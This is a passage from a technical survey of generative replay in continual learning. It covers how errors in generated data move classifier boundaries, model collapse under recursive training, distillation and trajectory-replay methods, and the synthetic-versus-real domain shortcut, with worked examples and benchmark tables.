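For a solver at the joint optimum, the log-odds that *x* is new are $3x-4.5$, so the probability is $1/(1+e^{4.5-3x})$. In a gradient step, each old example lowers the constant term, −4.5, in proportion to that probability, which averages 0.099 over real old values but 0.029 over generated ones. The new examples raise the constant by 0.099 on the same scale. The two effects balance with real data, but with generated data the increase is more than three times the decrease, so the boundary moves towards the old class, as expected.

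Other errors in the generated old class move the boundary as follows:

| Generated old class | Main boundary | Real old-class error | New-class error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Standard deviation 0.5 instead of 1 | 1.11 | 13.4% | 3.0% |
| Mean shifted by 0.5 away from the new class | 1.25 | 10.6% | 4.0% |
| Mean shifted by 0.5 towards the new class | 1.75 | 4.0% | 10.6% |
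| Half as many samples as there should be | 1.27 | 10.2% | 4.2% |

When generated samples of an old class are distorted towards the new class, they help preserve accuracy on the old class, but the classifier learns the new class poorly. A forgetting score doesn't include that loss.

Too little variety in the generated data does far more damage when each example has many measurements, and images have thousands. Suppose each example has ten independent measurements, the class means are 3 apart, and the generator halves the standard deviation in every direction. Joint training still has an error of 6.7%, but after replay, a solver flexible enough to fit both densities misclassifies about 65% of real old examples. This happens because a typical real old example is about 3.2 from the old mean and a typical generated one is only 1.6 from it, so the solver learns to classify anything far from the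 old mean as new. A solver restricted to a flat boundary can't do this, and its error remains at 13.4%.

The flexible solver has learned to separate generated inputs from real ones, which is the simplest form of the domain shortcut. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* reports the same outcome with photographs. A classifier trained on unmodified images from the text-to-image model Qwen-Image misclassified real pictures of old classes as new classes.

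### The boundary between two old classes

Density errors matter less when both classes are old. Cross-entropy trains the solver to match the mix of labels at each input. Let $g(x)$ be the density of the generated inputs and $q(c\,|\,x)$ the share of them at *x* with the label *c*. For two old classes *a* and *b*, the odds the solver learns are

$$\frac{(1-r)\,g(x)\,q(a\,|\,x)}{(1-r)\,g(x)\,q(b\,|\,x)}=\frac{q(a\,|\,x)}{q(b\,|\,x)}$$

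and for an old class *a* against a new class *n* they are

$$\frac{(1-r)\,g(x)\,q(a\,|\,x)}{r\,d_n(x)}$$

where $d_n(x)$ is the density of class *n* in the real data of the new task, including its share of that task. The generator's density cancels between two old classes, but remains between an old class and a new one. The first boundary therefore needs only correct labels and some samples nearby. The second also needs the right density of old examples around it.

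Suppose both classes in the one-measurement example are old, and an accurate frozen solver labels the generated values. The boundary stays at 1.5 even if the generator halves the spread of one or both classes. But the solver being trained gets fewer hard cases to learn from. Only 0.13% of each narrowed class lies on the far side of 1.5, compared with 6.7% of each real class, so it needs about fifty times as many samples to get as many hard cases.

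A conditional generator lacks this protection because it labels each sample with the class it was asked to generate, so the mix of labels at an input depends on the density it has learned for each class. Narrowing only one of the two classes would again move the boundary to 1.11. This is a drawback to weigh against the benefit Lesort and colleagues saw in conditional replay, that it avoids the old classifier's mistakes.

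### Bounds on the loss

*When Generator Replay Degrades* (2026) gives two upper bounds on how misleading replayed data can be. Let $P_t$ be the real data of old task *t* and $Q_t$ the replayed data. The average loss of a classifier *f* is $R_t(f)$ on the first and $\tilde R_t(f)$ on the second. Then

$$\big|R_t(f)-\tilde R_t(f)\big|\le L_x\,W_1(P_t,Q_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|R_t(f)-\tilde R_t(f)\big|\le B\,\mathrm{TV}(P_t,Q_t)$$

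The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. $L_x$ is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the input. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and *B* is the largest possible loss. For several old tasks, the combined bound is the sum of the bounds for each task, weighted by the task's share of the replay.

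The first bound follows from a known duality. $W_1$ equals the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over all functions whose slope never exceeds one. The loss divided by $L_x$ is one of these functions.

Both bounds compare two losses of the same classifier. Bounding the harm to a trained solver requires applying them twice, because replayed data can make the replay solution look better than it is and the joint solution look worse than it is. The extra joint loss is therefore at most 2(1 − *r*) times the bound.

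The one-measurement example shows how loose these bounds are. The total variation distance between the real and generated old class is 0.32, so error rates on the two could differ by up to 32 points. With the boundary at 1.11, they differ by 12 points. The Wasserstein distance is 0.40 and the jointly trained solver's cross-entropy has a maximum slope of 3, so the average loss on the two could differ by up to 1.20. The actual difference is 0.14. This second bound is loose because it allows for the loss being at its steepest everywhere, but the loss is nearly flat where most old values lie.

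The Wasserstein bound's slope assumption covers only inputs. If a generator reproduced the images perfectly but swapped their labels, the distance between inputs would be zero, but the loss could still be large. The bound therefore needs a distance that also counts label changes. The total variation bound covers labels if it compares input–label pairs, but it requires a maximum loss, and cross-entropy has none unless it is capped.

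For photographs, the total variation bound is almost uninformative. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) trained a classifier that almost perfectly separated real ImageNet photographs from generated images of the same classes. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, usually in 1,000 classes. On an equal mix of two distributions, no classifier can have an accuracy above (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between them. An accuracy of 99% would require a TV of at least 0.98, and the bound then allows nearly any loss.

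The same researchers produced the worst case experimentally by training a network on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. The network performed poorly on real images, which no test on generated images would have revealed. Yet for normally trained networks, errors on real and generated images were correlated. The paper attributes this to inductive bias, the tendency of networks to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Distances between distributions don't account for this bias, so they can't explain why imperfect replay often works.

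Direct evidence also links a larger mismatch to a larger loss of accuracy. *When Generator Replay Degrades* tested this in federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and a server combines their updates. The study weakened the training of one CIFAR-100 task and measured how much accuracy fell on later tasks. It also measured the mismatch between the weakened task's replayed and real samples, using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of features. The generator-based method with the largest mismatch, 0.19, lost 13.4 points of accuracy. A method that replays noisy class averages of features had the smallest mismatch, 0.06, and lost 1.9 points.

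The same relation held between runs of a single method. But poor training on one task could harm later tasks both through bad replay and directly, for instance by leaving the network with worse features. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

Replaying more samples gave only limited help in this setting. Raising replay from 20 to 100 samples per old class improved one generator-based method's accuracy from 35.9% to 43.2% when all devices had full data and the same task order. With incomplete data and different task orders, the method scored 27.9% even with 100 samples. Its accuracy on the newest task also fell sharply, so worse replay can't explain the whole drop.

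### Harder images, larger shortfalls

Before diffusion models, generative replay usually relied on VAEs and GANs, whose results worsened quickly as the images got harder. *Triple Memory Networks* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2020) collected published accuracies for three GAN-based methods, measured over all classes at the end of the sequence. MeRGAN uses a class-conditional GAN. DGMw (Dynamic Generative Memory) protects parts of its generator with learned masks and enlarges it for new tasks. ImageNet-50 is a random selection of 50 ImageNet classes.

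| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep generative replay | 85.40% | 47.28% | – | – |
| MeRGAN | 97.00% | 66.78% | – | – |
| DGMw | 96.46% | 74.38% | 56.21% | 17.82% |
| Joint training | 99.24% | 88.72% | 77.82% | 49.88% |

Only DGMw has a result for every dataset. Its accuracy is below that of joint training by 2.8 percentage points on MNIST, 14.3 on SVHN, 21.6 on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 on ImageNet-50. As a share of the joint accuracy, the loss rises from 3% on MNIST to 64% on ImageNet-50. Wang and colleagues also ran DGMw on the three harder datasets, and their results were within two points of the published ones.

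SVHN contains the same ten digits as MNIST, but it adds colour, backgrounds and neighbouring digits that the generator has to reproduce. The number of classes therefore can't explain the difference between the two. The researchers shrank the ImageNet pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as those in SVHN and CIFAR-10, so resolution doesn't explain the later steps either.

ImageNet-50 has five times as many classes, though, and image quality isn't the only thing that lowers accuracy there. iCaRL, which keeps 20 real images per class, reached only 28.98%. The gap between a method's accuracy and that of joint training includes every source of loss, such as having few samples and training in sequence.

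On CIFAR-100, Khademi Nori and Kim confirmed the result of van de Ven and colleagues that VAE-based replay barely improves on no replay.

### Training on generated data, testing on real data

Researchers can test a generator without running a whole task sequence by training a classifier only on generated samples and measuring the classifier's accuracy on real ones. Several groups invented this test independently. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) calls this accuracy the generator's fitting capacity. It falls when the generated samples are unrealistic or lack variety.

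Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, applied the test to ImageNet. They replaced every training image with a generated one of the same class, trained a standard network, ResNet-50, and tested it on real photographs. The table also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of image quality that compares the features of generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

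| Training images, 256 × 256 pixels | Accuracy on real photographs | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 73.09% | 2.47 |
| BigGAN-deep | 42.65% | 11.78 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.83% | 38.05 |

BigGAN-deep was one of the best GANs of its time, and its FID was much better than that of VQ-VAE-2, a kind of VAE. But a classifier trained on its images was 12 points less accurate than one trained on VQ-VAE-2's. The classifier's accuracy on individual classes also revealed classes that BigGAN-deep had failed to capture, which nobody had reported before. Choosing a generator for replay by its FID could therefore produce a less accurate classifier.

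Ravuri and Vinyals note that a generator that memorised its training set would get a perfect score on their test. This is a flaw in the test for most uses of a generator, but memorised images would be ideal for replay unless replay is being used to avoid keeping private data.

Later models produce far more convincing pictures, but many do worse on this test. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained a separate ResNet-50 on images from each of 13 text-to-image models, then tested each network on real ImageNet photographs and on new images from the model that generated its training data.

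| Training images | Real test images | Generated test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Flux-dev | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The network trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of these models, did best on real photographs. The one trained on Qwen's images did worst, although it classified nearly all new Qwen images correctly, so its errors on real photographs came from the training data rather than a failure to learn it. The paper suggests that the generated classes are easier to separate than real ones. This fits the one-measurement example, in which narrowing the old class cut the error on generated values to 1.3% while the error on real values doubled. Versions designed to produce an image in fewer steps also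 tended to do worse. SDXL scored 30.5%, and its "turbo" version 10.3%.

These models learned from general collections of captioned pictures, while BigGAN-deep trained on ImageNet itself. A generator closer to the target data can help. In the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Beyond Real Data*, adding generated images to real ones raised accuracy when the two distributions were close. Ravuri and Vinyals had less success on ImageNet, where low-variety BigGAN-deep images improved top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses) by 0.2%, and all other generated images lowered accuracy.

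The test can miss mismatches that matter for replay, because all of its training classes come from the generator and so it checks only boundaries between old classes. In the example with ten measurements, a generator that halved the spread of both classes would leave the boundary halfway between them. A classifier trained on its samples would get 93.3% of real examples right, the same as one trained on real data. But if that generator replayed one class alongside real examples of the other, a flexible solver would recognise only about 35% of real examples from the replayed class.

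## How the gap grows when the generator learns from its own output

The mismatch between generated and real data can grow over a sequence of tasks, because the generator learns each task from real data only once and from generated data after that.

Suppose the digits arrive in pairs. The first generator trains on real 0s and 1s. The second trains on real 2s and 3s, plus 0s and 1s from the first generator. The third learns its 0s and 1s from the second's output, and so on. When the solver learns 8 and 9, its replayed 0s come from the fourth generator, and only the first trained on real 0s. That fourth generator also produces the replayed 6s, but it learned those from real images. Labels pass through a similar chain, since each solver learns the old digits from its predecessor's outputs.

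### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

The simplest generator is a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which has only a mean and a variance. In each round, draw *n* samples from the current distribution and fit a new one by maximum likelihood, that is, choose the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/*n*. After *k* rounds, the expected variance is

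$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_k^2\big]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^k\sigma_0^2$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the original variance. With 20 samples per round, ten rounds leave 60% of it. Most runs do worse than this, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up. The median run keeps only a little over a third. The mean also wanders, and after ten rounds it is typically about 0.6 of the original standard deviation from where it started.

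Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the expected variance but doesn't stop the shrinkage. The median run still falls to about 60%, because random rises and falls multiply. For example, a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance converges to zero with probability one for any fixed *n* of at least 3. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the process as a random walk that very probably ends with a generator that produces nearly identical samples.

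According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the variance stays above zero over infinitely many rounds only if the number of samples grows faster than linearly from round to round. Even so, if round *k* uses 20*k* samples, the expected variance is still 86% of the original after ten rounds, and it takes more than 500,000 rounds to halve. With 60,000 samples in every round, the size of the MNIST training set, the expected variance falls by less than 0.02% over ten rounds. If finite samples were the only source of error, a replay generator could avoid nearly all of the error by producing more samples.

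### Errors that more samples don't remove

Generated samples can't supply information that the first generator failed to learn from its limited real data. Two other errors remain no matter how many samples the generator produces.

One error comes from the limits of the model family. If the real data has two clusters and the generator is a single Gaussian, the first fit merges them into one broad Gaussian. Refitting on unlimited samples from that Gaussian gives the same Gaussian. So this error appears at the first fit and doesn't grow, at least while the data stays the same. In continual learning, each new task changes the mixture that the generator has to fit, which can add new error.

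The other comes from imperfect training or sampling, such as a decoder that blurs images or a diffusion model that takes too few denoising steps. Each copy can repeat the flaw. If every round multiplies the standard deviation by 0.95, whatever the number of samples, it falls to 0.60 of the original after ten rounds. In the earlier example with one old and one new class, joint training misclassifies 6.7% of real old values. Replay from the first flawed copy raises this to 7.0%, and from the tenth to 11.0%.

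### Chains of retrained generators

Shin and colleagues found that errors barely accumulated along their chain of five MNIST solvers. Accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point, mostly at the first copy. But the test was lenient because all ten digits came from the generator. It covered only boundaries between old classes, where errors in the generator's density largely cancel, so a chain could lose much of its variety and still score well.

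Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, ran a harder test on Flower102, a set of roughly 8,000 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. They used a diffusion model and StyleGANv2, a GAN designed for high-quality images, each with and without the class as an input. They trained the first stage on the real photographs and each later stage only on the same number of samples from the stage before. They then compared each stage's output with the real data in four ways.

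- **FID** passes both sets of images through a standard network, Inception, and treats each set of features as a Gaussian. With means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$, it is $\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. It ignores labels.
- **Conditional FID** computes this distance separately for each class and averages the results. Features from all classes together form a star shape, with one arm per class, which a single Gaussian fits badly.
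- **Optimal transport dataset distance** is the lowest total cost of turning one labelled dataset into the other. The cost of matching two examples depends on how far apart the images are and how much the images of their two classes differ.
- **Classifier accuracy** is the score on real photographs of a network trained only on generated ones, as in Ravuri and Vinyals's test.

Both FID scores rose from stage to stage, until the generated flowers were as far from the real ones as CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles are. The dataset distance rose for the diffusion models but stayed stable for StyleGAN. For both types of generator, classifier accuracy fell almost to chance within a few stages.

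Zverev and colleagues conclude that the labels drift faster than the images. That would matter most for conditional generators, where the requested class serves as the label. In the MNIST chain, a solver relabelled the images at every step. StyleGAN's stable dataset distance is hard to reconcile with the collapse in accuracy, because the distance is supposed to take labels into account. At the least, a stable distance doesn't guarantee that the images are still useful for training.

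It is unclear how far these results apply to replay. The test was easier than replay because the generators never had to learn a new task, but harder because each stage trained on a small, fixed set of samples, whereas a replay generator can produce fresh ones throughout training. Conditional FID is also unreliable at this scale, because it estimates a covariance matrix for 2,048 features from about 80 images per class. This could distort the absolute scores, but probably not their steady rise.

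In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Zverev and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN on 100,000 points from five Gaussian clusters, then retrained it repeatedly on 5,000 of its own samples. The output drifted visibly away from the original clusters over ten stages. A Gaussian refitted to about 1,000 of its own samples each round, the same number per cluster as in the experiment, would lose only about 1% of its variance in ten rounds, so most of the drift presumably came from the way the GAN learns rather than from the sample size.

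### Is collapse inevitable?

The paper's theoretical argument compares two models, one trained on real old data and one on generated old data. Write $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ for the densities they learn. The paper defines the bias as the average difference in log-likelihood on real old examples:

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{real}}\big[\ln p_{\text{gen}}(x)-\ln p_{\text{real}}(x)\big]$$

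If the generated data misses part of the real data, $p_{\text{gen}}$ is low there and the bias is large and negative. This bias is a reasonable measure of harm, although in statistics the term normally means the difference between the average estimate over many training sets and the true value.

The paper also argues that low values of $p_{\text{gen}}$ on the old data increase the variance of the log-likelihood. This often happens, but it requires the log-likelihood to change by different amounts on different examples. In the Gaussian example, shrinking the generator's variance to 60% of the real data's variance raises the variance of the log-likelihood on real data from 0.5 to 1.4. But if a model learns the shape of the old data perfectly and produces it too rarely, giving every old example one hundredth of the correct density, the log-likelihood falls by 4.6 everywhere and its variance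 doesn't change.

Zverev and colleagues' argument covers only a single replacement of real data by generated data. It shows that a mismatch between the two does harm, but not that the mismatch grows with each round. They consider the limits of the model family the main cause of the mismatch, but that error alone doesn't grow when a generator is refitted to its own output. A generator that had memorised its training set could also reproduce it unchanged in every round. Their conclusion that collapse is inevitable therefore depends on a further assumption, that each copy adds new errors which later copies don't correct. Their experiments support this assumption for the generators they tested, but don't establish it for all generators.

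### How much of the decline comes from copying

Neither chain added new classes, so neither shows how quickly errors build up in an actual task sequence. In *Lifelong Generative Learning via Knowledge Reconstruction* (2022), Huang, An and colleagues trained generators on MNIST one digit at a time, with five passes over the data per task. After each task, they trained a classifier on generated images of all digits so far and tested it on real images. They also trained the same generators jointly on real images of all those digits.

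| Digits so far | VAE with replay | VAE, joint training | GAN with replay | GAN, joint training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| 5 | 93.2% | 95.4% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 90.3% | 55.2% | 58.5% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 85.9% | 46.4% | 51.7% |

The VAE's score fell by 17 points with replay and by 14 with joint training as the number of digits grew from two to ten, so most of the decline came from having more digits to generate and tell apart. Copying can account for at most the remaining difference, which after ten digits was about 3 points for the VAE and 5 for the GAN. The trend was clearer in image quality, where the VAE's FID worsened from 0.38 to 0.51 with replay but improved from 0.39 to 0.33 with joint training.

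### Risk bounds that add a term for every copy

Ye and Bors (2021), in *Lifelong Infinite Mixture Model Based on Knowledge-Driven Dirichlet Process*, derived an upper bound on a classifier's error that keeps track of the copies. Let $P_i^{(0)}$ be the real test distribution of task *i* and $P_i^{(1)}$ its real training set. Each later $P_i^{(k)}$ is the output of a generator trained on $P_i^{(k-1)}$, with labels from that stage's classifier. After *t* tasks, the error of a classifier *h* on the real test data satisfies

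$$R\big(h,P_i^{(0)}\big)\le R'\big(h,P_i^{(t-i+1)}\big)+\sum_{k=0}^{t-i}\Big[\Psi\big(P_i^{(k)},P_i^{(k+1)}\big)+\sigma_k\Big]$$

The term $R'$ is how often *h* disagrees with the best classifier for the latest copy, measured on that copy. The discrepancy $\Psi$ between two distributions is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often the pair disagrees on one distribution and how often it disagrees on the other. The last term, $\sigma_k$, combines the error of the best classifier for copy *k* with its disagreement with the best classifier for the next copy.

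The proof applies the triangle inequality at each step, so the distance from the first distribution to the last is at most the sum of the distances between consecutive distributions. It works only for a bounded loss that obeys this inequality, such as the error rate, so it doesn't cover cross-entropy.

After five tasks, the bound for the first task has five bracketed terms and the bound for the newest has one. The bounds for all five tasks have 15 terms in total, and with ten tasks there would be 55. *Lifelong Generative Modelling Using Dynamic Expansion Graph Model* (Ye and Bors, 2022) derives a similar bound for a VAE's average reconstruction error. If each generator exactly reproduced the mixture it trained on, the discrepancies between successive generators would vanish, and any number of copies would do no harm.

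The bound can grow even when the error doesn't, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, but the sum counts them all. For instance, ten random shifts of a distribution's mean typically move it only about three times as far as one shift, while the bound adds up all ten. The discrepancy measured directly between the real data and the latest copy is never larger than the sum.

Ye and Bors trained a single model on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN in turn. Its error on generated digits stayed stable, while its error on real digits rose, mostly in line with the discrepancy. As in the one-measurement example, testing only on generated data would have missed this rise.

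However, the number of copies poorly predicts which task is forgotten most. In a sequence of six datasets that began with MNIST and SVHN, a replay model with a single VAE ended with 90.5% on MNIST and 22.6% on SVHN, although the MNIST data had been copied one more time. MNIST's handwritten digits are easier to reproduce than SVHN's street photographs, and the fifth dataset, a variant of MNIST, probably also helped the model retain MNIST.

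Ye and Bors address this with a mixture of models, in which a new task gets its own component unless it closely resembles an earlier task. With one component per task, nothing needs copying, so each task's bound keeps only its first bracketed term. This raised accuracy on SVHN to 82.6% and the average over the six datasets from 67.2% to 84.2%. On MNIST in five tasks, the mixture scored 99.2% with five components, 96.8% with four and 91.4% with three. Smaller mixtures also have less capacity, so copying may not explain the whole drop. The mixture's memory use grows with the number of dissimilar tasks.

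### Replacing real data and accumulating it

Researchers outside continual learning study the same recursion under the name model collapse. They worry that future models will train on web data full of earlier models' output. The danger depends largely on whether generated data replaces the real data or is added to it.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked this out for linear regression. Each round generates *T* new labels from the last fitted model, with fresh noise, and fits the next model. The expected test error after *n* rounds is a constant, which depends on the noise, the input dimension and *T*, multiplied by a factor:

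| Training data in each round | Factor after *n* rounds | Factor after 10 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the latest generated data | $n$ | 10 |
| Only generated data, with *nT* samples in round *n* | $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$ | 2.9 |
| Real data and all generated data so far | $1+\frac1{2^2}+\dots+\frac1{n^2}$ | 1.5 |

When data accumulates, the batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the training set, so its noise shifts the fit proportionally less and adds only 1/*i*² to the squared error. These terms sum to at most π²/6, about 1.64, so the error stays bounded. Generating more data without keeping the old data slows the error's growth but doesn't stop it, as in the Gaussian example.

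Experiments with neural networks mostly agreed. VAEs that trained repeatedly on their own pictures of faces ended up producing a single kind of face. Keeping the real photographs and all earlier samples in the training data slowed the decline considerably, but the VAEs still lost details such as glasses. When generated data replaced the real data for a diffusion model of molecular shapes, however, most of the damage came in the first round and later rounds added little. A model family too limited to fit the real data exactly would produce this pattern.

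With each new task, generative replay adds real data for that task only. For old tasks, newly generated samples replace the earlier data, since the method exists to avoid keeping real data. The reassuring result for accumulating data therefore doesn't apply. A learner could store the first samples generated for each task and reuse them unchanged, which would stop errors from building up. But these samples would take as much memory as a buffer of real ones, so privacy would be the only reason to prefer them.

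### Generative distillation

Training the new generator on more than the old one's finished samples can also reduce copying errors. Huang and colleagues gave their VAE's old and new decoders the same random code and class, and trained the new decoder to produce the same image as the old one. They also added a check on how the encoder processes the VAE's own images. With both changes, accuracy after ten digits was 83.9%, compared with 82.7% for ordinary replay and 86.0% for joint training. Matching the decoders alone gave 82.3%, though with much better image quality than ordinary replay. The old decoder's errors still pass to the new one, because the old decoder's images are the training targets.

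Diffusion models offer more to match, since they make a prediction at every noise level. Ordinary replay uses only the end result. The old model generates an image $x$, the learner adds random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_s=\sqrt{\alpha_s}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_s}\,\epsilon$, where $\alpha_s$ sets the noise level *s*, and the new model learns to predict that noise. Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation*, kept the noisy image but changed the target to the old model's own prediction:

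$$L_{\text{replay}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_s,s)\big\rVert^2\qquad L_{\text{distil}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_s,s)-\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_s,s)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$ are the two models' noise predictions. Ideally both losses would produce the same model, but the results differ when the samples are flawed. Generating images is slow, so replay often uses only a few denoising steps, which produces blurred images. Suppose the old model generates a blurred T-shirt. Ordinary replay adds noise and trains the new model to recover the blurred T-shirt exactly, so the new model learns to leave out the fabric's texture. Given the same noisy image, the old model may still predict some texture, and distillation trains the new model to match that prediction.

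Masip and colleagues split Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. With ordinary replay, the generated images kept their outlines but lost more detail with every task. Distillation lowered the final FID from 211.8 to 23.5 on Fashion-MNIST and more than halved it on CIFAR-10. It required one extra prediction per replayed image and also kept the class proportions close to those from joint training.

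The solver, a classifier that used the generator for replay, gained less. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 72% on Fashion-MNIST, where joint training reached 92%. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, the generated images were far better, but accuracy rose only from 26% to 31%, compared with 19% without replay and 77% with joint training.

The target seems to matter more than the quality of the replayed image. Ordinary replay did worse than distillation even when the old model took 100 denoising steps. Distilling on pure noise instead of generated images also worked better than ordinary replay, although the model then produced too many images of the newest classes. However, Masip and colleagues chose the weight of the distillation loss by running the whole task sequence several times, which a real continual learner can't do.

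### Trajectory replay

*Trajectory Replay*, published in October 2026, updates the generator without using any finished samples. It uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion. The model learns a velocity field, which gives the direction and speed at which each point should move from random noise at time 0 to a realistic image at time 1. To generate an image, the model follows these velocities in small steps, each of which adds a small error.

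Ordinary replay follows this path to the end and trains on the resulting image, including the errors from all the steps. Trajectory replay picks a random time *s*, follows the old model's path only that far, and trains the new velocity field to match the old one at the point it has reached. The loss for the update after *k* tasks is

$$J=\lambda_k\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_{\text{new}}(x_s)-v_{\text{old}}(x_s)\big\rVert^2+(1-\lambda_k)\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_{\text{new}}(z_s)-u_s\big\rVert^2$$

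where $x_s$ is a point on the old model's path. For the new task, $z_s$ is a point on the straight line between random noise and a real image, and $u_s$ is the velocity along that line. Stopping at a random time halves the average number of steps. Errors in those steps change where the comparison takes place, but the target is still the old model's actual velocity at that point.

The best solution has a simple form. Let $p_s$ and $p'_s$ be the densities of old and new points at time *s*, and $b_s$ and $b'_s$ the two tasks' velocities. At each point *x*, the loss is a weighted sum of squared distances to the two velocities, so their weighted average minimises it:

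$$v^*_s(x)=\frac{\lambda\,p_s(x)\,b_s(x)+(1-\lambda)\,p'_s(x)\,b'_s(x)}{\lambda\,p_s(x)+(1-\lambda)\,p'_s(x)}$$

Multiplying this velocity by the mixture's density gives the combined flow of probability for both tasks. Moving samples along this velocity therefore produces old and new data in the proportions λ and 1 − λ. Setting $\lambda_k=k/(k+1)$ gives each of five tasks a fifth of the final samples. With a constant λ of one half, the first task would get only a sixteenth.

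The table shows the FID of the final generator. The flow-matching replay methods use this equal weighting. ImageNet-100, which contains 100 ImageNet classes, is split into three tasks here, and the other two datasets into five each.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint training | 12.5 | 25.9 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion: new data only | 67.7 | 53.6 | 105.8 |
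| Diffusion: generative replay | 184.9 | 84.3 | 106.3 |
| Diffusion: generative distillation | 25.5 | 38.5 | 85.5 |
| Flow matching: new data only | 64.6 | 51.2 | 103.4 |
| Flow matching: generative replay | 63.9 | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Flow matching: trajectory replay | 22.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 |

On CIFAR-10, generative replay gave a worse FID than training on new data alone, with either type of model. The generated images of old classes were so poor that including them did more harm than good. Trajectory replay did far better than generative replay with the same type of model. It did no better than generative distillation on CIFAR-10 but clearly better on ImageNet-100.

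The paper reports lower FIDs for some versions that choose λ at each update, such as 31.4 on CIFAR-10. These versions score every candidate λ on validation data from both the old tasks and the new one. A learner that must discard its old data couldn't do this, so the equal weighting is the fairer comparison.

Two biological applications suggest that trajectory replay's advantage over generative replay grows with the number of copies. In the first, models learned how gene activity in cells changes when individual genes are suppressed, or when the cells are exposed to signalling proteins called cytokines. Trajectory replay was only slightly better than generative replay on the gene-suppression data, which involved a single update, but clearly better on the cytokine data, a sequence of five tasks. In the second, a model learned microscope images from three batches of experiments, one after another.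 Over all batches, trajectory replay had an FID of 17.2 and generative replay 22.2. The difference was largest on the oldest batch, where the scores were about 40 and 71. Generative distillation did worse on these images than training on new data alone, so its success on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 doesn't extend to every kind of image.

Matching the old model's velocities removes much of the error that sampling adds to each copy, but if the old model has missed a kind of image, the new model will miss it too. Such errors may still compound over long sequences of tasks, and the paper tested at most five. Its image benchmarks also measure only the generator. A classifier can't train on velocities, so its replay still requires finished images, including any sampling errors.

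## How a classifier learns to tell generated images from real ones

In class-incremental learning with generative replay, every old-class image in the training data is generated and every new-class image is real. Knowing whether an image is generated is therefore enough to tell whether its class is old or new. If the generator leaves a consistent trace, such as blur or an unusual texture, a classifier can separate old classes from new ones by that trace alone.

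At test time all images are real, so images of the old classes no longer carry the generator's trace. A classifier that relies on this trace (the domain shortcut) assigns a real photograph of an old class to one of the new classes. The shortcut interferes less with telling old classes apart, because the generated images of all those classes carry much the same trace.

In the earlier example with ten measurements, only a flexible solver could learn the shortcut. When generated images differ from real ones in a consistent direction, a linear classifier can learn it too.

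### A linear example

Suppose a network turns each image into two numbers. The content number is −1 for the old class and +1 for the new one. The origin number is −2 for a generated image and +2 for a real one. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and labels the image "new" if the sum is positive.

*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* derives what gradient descent learns in this situation. With the usual logistic loss, a training example with features *z* and label *y* (−1 for old, +1 for new) moves the weights in the direction *yz*. A generated old image gives −1 × (−1, −2) = (1, 2), and a real new image also gives (1, 2). Starting from zero, the weights therefore stay proportional to (1, 2) throughout training. With weights of exactly 1 and 2, the scores are:

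| Image | Content | Origin | Score | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated, old class (training) | −1 | −2 | −1 − 4 = −5 | old |
| Real, new class (training) | +1 | +2 | +1 + 4 = +5 | new |
| Real, old class (test) | −1 | +2 | −1 + 4 = +3 | new |

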